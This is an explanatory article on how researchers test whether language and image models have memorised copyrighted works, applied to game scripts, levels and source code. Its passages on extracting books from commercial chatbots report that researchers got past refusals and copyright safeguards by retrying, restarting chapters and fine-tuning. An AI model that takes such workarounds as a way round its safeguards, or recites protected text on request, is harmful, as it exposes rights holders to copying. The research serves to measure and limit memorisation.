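# Copyrighted Games in AI Training Data: Testing Whether a Model Can Reproduce a Game's Code or Assets

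## How game material enters a model and the ways it can come out

Generative models produce text, code, pictures, sound or video on request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing material, much of it copied automatically, or scraped, from the web, and a good part of it under copyright. Video games appear in this material mostly in pieces, such as dialogue on a fan site, a screenshot in a review, or a few thousand lines of code in a public archive. Contamination here means the presence of copyrighted works in a model's training data, with the risk that the model reproduces them. (Researchers also use the word for test questions that leak into training data, a separate problem.) Whether a model can reproduce a particular game depends on which pieces were in its training data and what it retained of them.

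### From scraped data to weights

A language model, which writes prose and code, works with tokens (words or parts of words). Training starts with the model's weights, which are a long list of numbers, and a large body of text split into tokens. The training program has the model assign a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights so that the actual next token would get a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed. To write, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Given "It's dangerous to go", a model trained on enough text about *The Legend of Zelda* will put most of the probability on "alone".

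Over a longer passage the probabilities multiply. For a prompt p and a passage of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

P(passage | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and each token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. If each token has a probability of 0.5, which is still a strong preference, the model will produce the passage about once in a quadrillion tries. So a model that reliably reproduces a long passage word for word must give nearly every token a probability close to 1, and ordinary fluency rarely produces probabilities that high.

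A model's weights are a fixed set of numbers, with no separate files inside. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that even a model's builders typically can't say where in the weights a given piece of information is stored, so nearly all the evidence about stored works comes from outputs. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, commonly by a different method in which the training program adds noise to a picture and adjusts the weights until the model can remove the noise. The result is also a fixed set of numbers.

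Game material can enter a model at more than one stage of training. The main round uses a large collection of scraped data. Afterwards, someone may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set chosen for a purpose. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloadable image model on the sprites of one game series adds those sprites to its training data, even if the model's original developer never had them.

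### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

*The Files are in the Computer*, a law review essay by Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), provides the usual definitions of memorisation, extraction and regurgitation. A model has memorised an item when an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that specific item can be recovered from the model by any means. Extraction occurs when a user intentionally obtains such a copy from the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it, so every extraction is also a regurgitation.

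On this account, memorisation happens during training, and the outputs only reveal it. OpenAI answered the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit by blaming the newspaper's prompts, which it called adversarial. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the model must already have stored an article for a prompt to bring it out. Whether the weights are then a copy in the legal sense is a separate dispute. A failure to extract an item doesn't show that the model lacks it, because testers may not have found the right prompt, or a commercial service may be filtering its outputs.

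The words "that specific item" exclude much of what people loosely call memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe an image generator that drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Anyone would recognise him, but the model had no such picture to copy. It had learned what Vader looks like from many pictures and applied that to a new scene. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* uses the term more broadly and counts Pikachu's appearance in videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 as memorisation. A game publisher may not care about the label, since a recognisable character can be trouble in court either way. But the distinction is important to a tester, because a new picture of Pikachu doesn't identify any image that the developer trained on.

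### Why training keeps some items and loses others

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported cause of memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls it the most widely corroborated result in the literature, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on data with the duplicates left in produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on cleaned data. Models seldom memorise items that appear only rarely. *Merlin* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that exact repeats make up 6.7% of C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 18.6% of the news collection RealNews. It also cites a finding that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. Public code archives contain many near-duplicates because programmers copy whole projects and then change a few lines.

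Most of this evidence is observational, which makes it hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was frequent or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models. They took a large English corpus, removed anything that matched their test passages, and then inserted each passage a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). At the same number of repeats, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the data. Models with 8 billion weights memorised passages after fewer repeats than models with 1 billion. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them.

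Commercial models have far more weights than these and train on far more data, and those two differences have opposite effects on memorization. The experiment therefore can't show how many times a line of game dialogue must be repeated before a commercial model reliably stores it. Wei and colleagues also inserted passages from popular and unpopular books at equal rates and found almost no difference in how well the models retained them. If the same is true of games, a hit is at greater risk mainly because more copies of its text and pictures are in circulation. Programmers have pasted the short routine in *Quake III Arena* that approximates an inverse square root into articles and other projects for two decades, so a model is much more likely to have memorized it than the ordinary code around it.

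A model can't always reproduce a work that was in its training data. Lemley and Cooper describe getting a near-exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), by prompting it with a snippet from the opening. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced a plausible story that wasn't Kadrey's text. The story did name his hero, James Stark, although the prompt hadn't, so the model had retained facts about the book even though this test didn't detect that it had retained the text.

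Distinctive items are more useful as evidence than generic ones. A capable model will write a standard loop, or a stock phrase like "press any key to continue", whether or not it trained on the game in question. General patterns don't predict an arbitrary constant or a private joke in a comment, so chance is a poor explanation when a model reproduces one intact. Whether training favours distinctive items is less clear than the effect of repetition.

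### What a game consists of

A game is many works in one package, and each part has its own way onto the web.

| Part | What it is | Likely way into training data |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program as its developers wrote it | Official releases; leaks |
| Compiled program | The machine code that players receive | Seldom directly; decompiled versions in public repositories |
| Art and textures | Drawings, surfaces, interface graphics | Screenshots, publicity images, fan archives |
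| 3D models | The geometry of characters and objects | Fan uploads; otherwise only as pictures |
| Sound | Music, effects, recorded voices | Videos of play, soundtrack uploads |
| Dialogue | Spoken lines and on-screen text | Fan wikis, transcripts, subtitles |
| Levels | Maps and the placing of things in them | Wiki maps, walkthrough videos, files from modders |
| Characters | Names, looks, personalities | Pictures, videos, wikis, fan art |
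| Rules | What players can do and what follows | Manuals, reviews, wikis, forums |

Of all the parts of a game, source code has the fewest ways into training data. Some studios publish it. id Software released the code of *Doom* in 1997, though without the art and levels, which players still had to buy. Published code normally stays under copyright, with a licence that sets the terms of reuse. Other code leaks, as *Half-Life 2*'s did in 2003. Few developers of commercial models disclose their training data in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it includes a particular leak.

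The third way game material can enter a model is through decompilation, which means reconstructing readable source code from the compiled program. Volunteers have done this for a number of popular games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes the strictest form, "matching" decompilation, in which the reconstructed code must compile to a file identical to the original byte for byte. Volunteers had worked on some of these projects for five or six years before AI tools took over the final part. The reconstructed source still differs from the studio's, because compiling usually removes the programmers' comments and many of their names for functions and variables, so the volunteers invent their own. If a model recites such code, the invented names will show that it memorised the volunteers' version.

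For most commercial games, none of these openings exists. The studio keeps the source code, and players get only machine code, which people who assemble text for training have little reason to keep. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation so that a model can memorise only what was in its training data, allowing for small variations. So unless the owner supplied the code privately, a model can hardly have memorised source code that never left the studio, though it may well have memorised the game's dialogue. Many games also run on an engine, the general-purpose software beneath the game, and the source code of some engines, such as Godot, is public. Reproducing engine code is therefore not evidence that a model has memorised the code of a game built on that engine.

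Copyright doesn't cover all these parts equally. It protects expression, meaning the particular code, drawings, words and music, and leaves ideas, facts, rules and methods free to use. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction for text, where facts are generally outside copyright but their wording can be protected. Anyone may make a puzzle game in which a completed row of blocks disappears, but they may not copy another studio's code or music for it. Characters and a game's overall look are harder to classify, and courts decide those cases with tests of similarity.

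### Recall, copying and rebuilding

A model that produces something very like an existing game may have recalled the game's material from its weights, copied or translated files and web pages it could read while it worked, or rebuilt the game from descriptions or from watching or playing it. Only recall is evidence that the game's own code or art was in the training data.

Copying is the easiest to mistake for recall. In a deliberately silly experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave a language model passages and told it to repeat them. It repeated 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere equally well, so its success is not evidence of memorisation. The complaint about loaded prompts is fair here. Few testers would make so obvious a mistake, but a software agent (a model that runs programs and reads files over many steps) can do something similar at length, and the transcript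 may look like recall.

A game designer's account shows how a model behaves when it needs to be given a game's data. In *Taking 2 Games Apart with AI*, Sulman (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to merge two games for Sega's Mega Drive console, *Thunder Force III* and *IV*. At first Claude could offer only the skeleton of a conversion program, tested on made-up data. Once it had the real data from both games, it built a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, and began to take the games apart.

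Larger projects work on the same principle. In a matching decompilation, the agent writes code, compiles it, compares the result with the shipped program and tries again, for hours if necessary, without a human checking the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, one developer's agents rebuilt the source of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* until 83% of its functions matched the 2009 original byte for byte. The number of tokens used suggests that the agents were not simply retrieving memorised code. Luke Dicken, formerly head of AI at the publisher Take-Two, was plainly thinking of the shipped program too when Parker (2026) asked him about the AI-made game copies of autumn 2026 in *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche*. He expected a push towards streaming, since nobody can decompile a program they can't get hold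 of. Streaming would not stop a model from reproducing code it had already memorised.

A model can rebuild a game from descriptions of how it works, without the original program or a stored copy of it. Fans have documented how each of the four ghosts in *Pac-Man* chooses its path, in enough detail for a programmer or a model to write new code for the chase. The result may play just like the original without containing any line of its code. If the model had no access to files or the web, its success suggests that the training data included descriptions of the game, though for a famous game that was never in doubt.

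The three can mix within a single job. An agent with web access may download a volunteer decompilation halfway through, so that its output contains copied code that looks recalled. Conversely, an agent working offline from only the compiled program might, in principle, start using the volunteers' peculiar function names. Those names aren't in the file it was given, so if they are too unusual to be a lucky guess, they came from the weights.

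## Tests that ask a model to continue a known text

The most direct test for recall is to give a model the beginning of a known passage and compare what it writes next with the real continuation. In the standard version, a tester splits 100 tokens of text in half, prompts the model with the first 50 (the prefix), and holds back the other 50 (the suffix). The model continues the prefix by picking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and the tester counts a success only if the output matches the suffix exactly. The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots are further trained to reply to users, so they often comment on a passage instead of continuing it.

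*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the shortest match that researchers generally accept as evidence of memorisation. Shorter matches happen too often without it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data with 5,000 from entries that postdate it. When the model had to produce the next ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent hits needed no memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match among the newer passages turned out to be text that the model had seen elsewhere.

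The prompt also mustn't give away the answer. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from large models after fine-tuning, which can make a chatbot output text it normally withholds. Cooper disputes that figure, and published the critique because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the paper. The prompts were plot summaries about half as long as the passages they described, and the headline measure counted any run of five matching words in any of a hundred outputs per passage. The researchers discounted five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a phrase like "two cups on the table", Cooper's example, can appear in a kitchen scene without having been memorised. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, were extracted from the models. Without a control, though, the five-word measure can't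 show how much of each book the models had memorised, which is the point in dispute.

### Measuring the probability of an exact copy

A single greedy continuation can miss text that the model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 1 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the standard test recorded a failure. Yet the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, so sampling from the model under the same settings would produce it about one time in seven.

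With an open-weight model, a tester can calculate this probability without generating anything, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the suffix's tokens. Call the result p. If the draws are independent, the chance of missing the suffix in all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one exact copy in n draws) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.01, 100 draws produce the suffix at least once 63% of the time, and it takes 299 draws to reach 95%. The table gives p and the number of draws for four per-token probabilities:

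| Probability of each token | p for a 50-token suffix | Draws for a 95% chance of an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.50 | practically zero | over 3 quadrillion |

The provider of a commercial model usually doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the tester has to make the draws and count the copies. If 299 draws produce no copy, the formula implies that p is probably below 1%. But the tester couldn't rule out a p of 0.1%, because a suffix with that probability would fail to appear in about three out of four runs of 299 draws.

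Exact matching also misses copies that differ by a single word. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text and two near-identical continuations had a combined probability of 35.8%, two and a half times the figure for the exact text alone. Adding up every near-verbatim version is impossible in practice. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues therefore used a form of beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once, and added up the probabilities of the near-verbatim ones it found. The sum is a minimum for the true probability and takes about as much computation as 20 draws. When they tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia this way, the share of passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

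### Two hundred books and fourteen open-weight models

Most early studies drew passages at random from the training data and reported an average, which is of little use to the owner of a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead measured book by book how much of 200 books each of 14 models had memorised. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

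The probabilistic test covered the whole length of each book, with a new 100-token passage starting every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages. A suffix counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one extracted suffix.

For most models and most books, coverage was close to zero. The exceptions were large. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Raising the threshold shows how readily the text comes out:

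| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

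All three models had both books in their training data. On random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was only about 0.6%, so the average does not show that the model contains *1984* almost in full. Similarly, a low average across game scripts would not show how much of any one game's script a model contains.

Coverage depends on the model as much as on the book. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Within Meta's series, newer versions had usually memorised more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to choices made in training, but they couldn't identify which choices because few developers publish enough detail. They also didn't know for certain whether the training data for DeepSeek and Qwen included the whole book.

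Two controls make it unlikely that the positive results are due to chance. The researchers ran the same procedure with Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data included no whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only four short passages, all famous quotations that it could have learned from many other places, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Llama models on novels from 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix in those novels came anywhere near the threshold. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the novel they describe most fully, the most likely suffix had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

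High coverage doesn't by itself mean that someone could extract a readable book from the model. The sliding test takes every prompt from the book, so a person would already need a copy. The near-complete *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B came from a separate experiment, in which the researchers started with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let the model continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and similar details. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, and it depended on control over decoding that commercial services don't offer.

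### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get whole books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, usually part of its first sentence or two, and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the real continuation, they kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book.

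The output ran to tens of thousands of words and drifted in and out of the original, so neither exact matching nor a 50-token comparison would do. The researchers devised a score, near-verbatim recall, for the share of a book that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact blocks and in the right order. A program computes it as follows:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeat the search on the text before and after it.
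2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

Both joining steps also require the gap to be about as long in the output as in the book. Suppose a model's output matches a 10,000-word script in runs of 60, 30 and 45 words, with one wrong word after the first run and six after the second. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 90 words, and step 3 adds the other 45. The 135 matching words give a recall of 1.35%. Without the last run, the block would have only 90 words and the score would be zero. The measure therefore misses some real extraction, which the researchers accepted to keep out coincidental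 matches.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the direct request and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book near-verbatim. The longest single blocks were 9,070 words from Gemini and 6,337 from Grok, and the runs cost about $2.44 and $8.16. Google's safeguards against reciting copyrighted text had interrupted some earlier Gemini runs, and the researchers adjusted their set-up before this one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got past the refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%.

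*Harry Potter* was unusual here too. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments gave a recall of 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. Randomly chosen books would probably have given lower recall. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers also tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and none of the models got past the opening.

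These figures aren't a ranking of the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mainly reported the run that recovered the most. Results for commercial models also depend on when and how someone asks. Only months later, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as refusing to produce long excerpts when asked directly.

Newer versions have since replaced all four models, and researchers don't appear to have repeated the book test on them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, provides a loosely related check. Several models, including GPT-6-sol, wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, some of which were probably in the training data. Outside the abstracts, the GPT models' papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the originals. But nobody had asked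 the models to continue or recite the originals, and a conference paper has far fewer copies online than *Harry Potter*. The result gives some reassurance about ordinary use, but it doesn't show whether a current model would recite a popular book on request.

### Dialogue and levels from games

The same tests should work on game scripts, since they are text, but the published checks on games have mostly used looser measures. The most detailed check is in *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that scores models on how well they play six well-known games. The paper raises the concern that a model might do well in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game about spotting contradictions in testimony, because it had read the script, which fans have transcribed and posted online.

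The researchers asked eleven models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases. They then compared the results with the real text using Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.86 on the first case and 0.90 on the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87 on both, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.49 and 0.73. The real scripts of the two cases score 0.60 against each other, so the best models' output plainly drew on knowledge of the specific case.

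The scores don't measure whether the models knew the exact wording. A good paraphrase of a cross-examination could score about as high as a transcript, and a model could have learned the facts of the case from a plot summary. The scores are therefore good evidence that the training data included material about *Ace Attorney*, but only weak evidence that a model would reproduce its dialogue. Counting long exact matches in the same outputs would have tested regurgitation much better.

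The scores correlated with success at the game, at 0.77 across the eleven models. The benchmark's makers then replaced the names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from the evidence, and they report that the correlation disappeared. That claim may be too strong, because the correlation was still 0.62 and the reported significance level fits a sample of only six models, too few to distinguish a weaker correlation from none.

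In a different kind of test, six models had to put ten shuffled frames from the start of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* back in order. The best, o3, had an accuracy of 31%, compared with 9% for random ordering. The models could see the frames and could have used clues such as Mario's position, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that any frame was stored in the weights.

They also asked five models to describe the first level in 18 steps and compared the answers with a fan wiki's description. The closest answer, again from o3, had a similarity score of 0.75, lower than the 0.84 between the wiki's own descriptions of the first and second levels. That is evidence against the models having stored the wiki's text, although two pages from one wiki probably share a format and stock phrases that raise their similarity. *FlashAdventure* (2025), another benchmark, quizzed two models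 about specific situations in adventure games. It found no sign of prior knowledge in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reported what it describes as contamination and hallucination in GPT-4o's answers to three of ten questions. Those questions, too, were about what happens in a game and what the player should do, so they can't detect stored dialogue.

The prefix-suffix test is awkward to apply to a game's dialogue because the lines are short. The *Zelda* line "It's dangerous to go alone! Take this." has only seven words, far fewer than the 37 or so that make a match persuasive. A 50-token suffix will often cover several lines by different speakers, so the tester has to decide how to write the speakers' names. It makes sense to copy the layout of the transcripts that circulate online, since they are the most likely source of any memorised text.

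The order of a game's dialogue can also distort the score. Unlike a novel, a game with branching conversations may have its text in one order in its files and another on each fan site. Near-verbatim recall counts only blocks that appear in the same order as in the reference text, so a model that recited a wiki's transcript perfectly could score badly against the studio's own script. Scoring each conversation separately would avoid most of this problem, but conversations of under 100 words would need a lower minimum match length, which increases the risk of chance matches. Source code is less affected because its order is fixed within each file.

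### What a failed test leaves open

A failed extraction doesn't prove that the text was missing from the training data, because a different test may recover it. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the text by restarting at the beginning of each chapter and retrying after refusals.

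A passage can also be stored in a model's weights yet be so unlikely to be output that nobody would ever see it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author, which the model couldn't have memorised. They removed quotations of older material from the newer book, found the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage, and treated anything above that threshold in the older book as memorised. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was about 10⁻²¹ and 68.5% of the book was above it, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A tester making a thousand attempts a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to generate a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹.

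One of the four books, *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorisation at all, although Meta had trained on it.

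## Tests on code: identical text and identical behaviour

The best-known case of a model reproducing part of a video game dates from July 2021, a few days after GitHub previewed Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer Armin Ronacher got it to output the fast inverse square root routine from *Quake III Arena*. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) reports that the output was complete, including the comments. The routine estimates 1/√x, which a 3D game calculates constantly for lighting and reflections. It treats the bits of x as a whole number, halves it, subtracts the result from the constant 0x5F3759DF, and refines the answer with one step of Newton's method.

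A programmer would not reproduce these comments by chance, and the constant is nearly as distinctive. *Generalising the Fast Reciprocal Square Root Algorithm* (2023) reports that a slightly different constant, 0x5F375A86, gives a smaller maximum error, so someone who worked out the trick independently would probably not arrive at the one in *Quake*. But Ronacher was trying to get this result. DeVault, who founded a company that competes with GitHub, notes in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* that the prompt was suggestive and included "float Q_", the start of the original function. Copilot also added a licence notice with the wrong author and much looser terms than the GPL, the licence id Software had used. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a derived work to use the same terms, so a programmer who trusted the notice could have broken the licence without knowing it.

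The routine is a poor guide to whether a model can reproduce the rest of a game's code. It is older than the game, and its inventors took the underlying trick from an unpublished paper of 1986. After id Software released the source in 2005, enthusiasts worked out how the routine functioned, and many tutorials now explain it step by step, as Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3* describes. Copilot could have learned the routine from any of those tutorials, so its output doesn't show that the *Quake III* repository was in the training data. Enthusiasts haven't studied and explained the code that saves a player's progress or opens a menu in the same way.

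### Four types of copied code

Tests that compare wording work fairly well for novels, but a programmer can rename every variable in a function without changing what it does. Researchers who study copied code call the copies clones and sort them into four types. The table shows each type for a line that takes three health points for every metre a character falls beyond twelve:

`if (height > 12) health -= (height - 12) * 3;`

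| Type | What differs from the original | Example | A method that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Spacing and comments | `if (height > 12) health -= (height - 12) * 3; // ouch` | Text comparison, ignoring comments |
| II | Names | `if (h > 12) hp -= (h - 12) * 3;` | Token matching, ignoring names |
| III | Some statements | `if (h > 12 && !flying) hp -= (h - 12) * 3;` | Syntax-tree comparison |
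| IV | Everything except the behaviour | `hp -= 3 * max(0, h - 12);` | Execution |

Token matching splits both programs into names, numbers and symbols, and looks for shared sequences. If the tool replaces every name with the same placeholder, renaming no longer hides a copy. A syntax tree represents the nested structure of a program, such as a condition with a comparison and a subtraction inside it. Adding a check to one line leaves most of the tree intact, so comparing the trees still finds the match. Execution tests run both programs on the same inputs and compare their results instead of their text.

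Running the code can also miss an obvious copy. The Type III line gives a different result from the original whenever the character is flying, although anyone reading the two lines would see the resemblance. Identical behaviour does not prove copying either, because any competent programmer who was told the fall-damage rule could write the Type IV line.

### Comparing what the code does

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, devised a test for models that reproduce the behaviour of a training function in different words. It compares a target model, which trained on the function, with a reference model that is as similar as possible but didn't train on it. Both models receive the same prompt. Let x be the training function, t the target's version and r the reference's. The target has memorised the function's behaviour if all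 three of these conditions hold:

1. t behaves like x: S(x, t) ≥ 0.8, where S is the share of test inputs on which two functions give the same result.
2. t doesn't read like x: B(x, t) < 0.75, where B is the BLEU score, a measure of how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share. Identical texts score 1.
3. r doesn't behave like x: S(x, r) < 0.8.

The comparison with the reference makes this a counterfactual definition, because it depends on what the model would have written if it hadn't trained on the function. Ideally the reference would be trained on the same data minus that function, but retraining a large model for every function is far too expensive. Meeus and colleagues therefore used earlier and later versions of the same models. For OLMo-3, an open model released in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, the reference was the version from the end of the main round of training, and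 the target was the version after a further round on selected data. They paired StarCoder with StarCoderBase, the model its developers had started from, and the finished CrystalCoder with an earlier version of itself.

The procedure for each pair was as follows:

1. Take functions of 10 to 50 lines from the target's later training data. A language model acting as judge keeps those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as pricing rules. Between 7% and 10% passed, and the researchers kept up to 5,000 per dataset.
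2. Give both models the function's signature (its name, inputs and type of result) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. Leave out any description of what the function does, and let each model write the rest by greedy decoding.
3. Have a coding agent, Claude Code, build an environment in which the original runs, and design ten inputs for it.
4. Run all three functions on each input and record everything an observer could see, including returned values, errors, printed text, changed variables and files written. Two runs match only if all of this agrees.
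5. Accept the score only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, which together exercised 80% of its lines and produced at least two different results.

The agent is necessary because real functions rarely run on their own. When the researchers had a language model write the inputs and supporting code without an agent's repeated attempts, the result was usable for at most 12.8% of one set of Python functions, compared with 90.2% for the agent. Game code would probably be harder to run, because a function that moves an enemy may depend on the map, the clock and the physics engine, and the agent would have to build a stand-in for each.

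In one example, a function in the training data calculated sales commission from a city and a sales volume, using a table of rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Given only the signature, the larger OLMo-3 target wrote a function for the same three Bulgarian cities, with the same sales thresholds but a different structure. Its BLEU score was 0.26, but it gave the same result as the original on eight of the ten inputs. The reference model wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles and other American cities, and matched the original on none of the inputs. A model could similarly reproduce the numbers in a game's table of item drop rates while rewriting every line of the code.

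### How much the text comparison misses

Under all three conditions, the target models reproduced the behaviour but not the wording of 0.3% to 3.4% of the filtered functions, depending on the model and dataset. The larger OLMo-3 model had the highest rates, at 1.0% to 3.4%, followed by the smaller version at 0.7% to 2.8%. The rates for StarCoder and CrystalCoder were 0.3% to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues suggest that these two were weaker at programming and so produced less working code of any kind. StarCoder's reference model had also been trained on the same Python code, so that comparison measured only the effect of further passes over it.

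For the larger OLMo-3 model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged, and execution rejected 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged. One of the rejected functions, which requests ratings from the book site Goodreads, was a copy with a BLEU score of 0.88. The target had replaced the author's access key with a variable name, which made every run differ, so the behaviour score was zero. A tester looking for copied game code therefore needs both methods.

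The results on CraneCode, a collection of 5,000 Python functions, show why the reference model is important. The larger OLMo-3 target reproduced about 80 of the functions (1.6%) near-verbatim, but the reference model, which hadn't trained on CraneCode, reproduced about 60 (1.2%). Only about 25 (0.5%) were reproduced by the target alone. This is slightly more than the difference between the two totals because the reference also reproduced a few functions that the target didn't. Without a reference, a tester would have attributed all 80 to training on CraneCode, roughly three times the number that only the target reproduced.

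Both models may have memorised some of the functions that they both reproduced, because CraneCode consists of rewritten public code and both may have trained on the earlier versions. Other functions may be boilerplate that any capable model would write. A match from the reference model means only that the reproduction can't be attributed to the later round of training. This would be a problem when testing a game whose code is on many sites, because an earlier version of the model has probably trained on it too.

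The reference model has also had less training on code than the target. In a Rust example, its code used the same hash function and the same test for five leading zeros as the original, but it relied on an outdated library and returned the wrong pair of values, so it scored zero. The target's version worked. The definition counts this difference as memorisation, although part of it may be because the target had learned to write better Rust. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that general improvement could account for some of their results.

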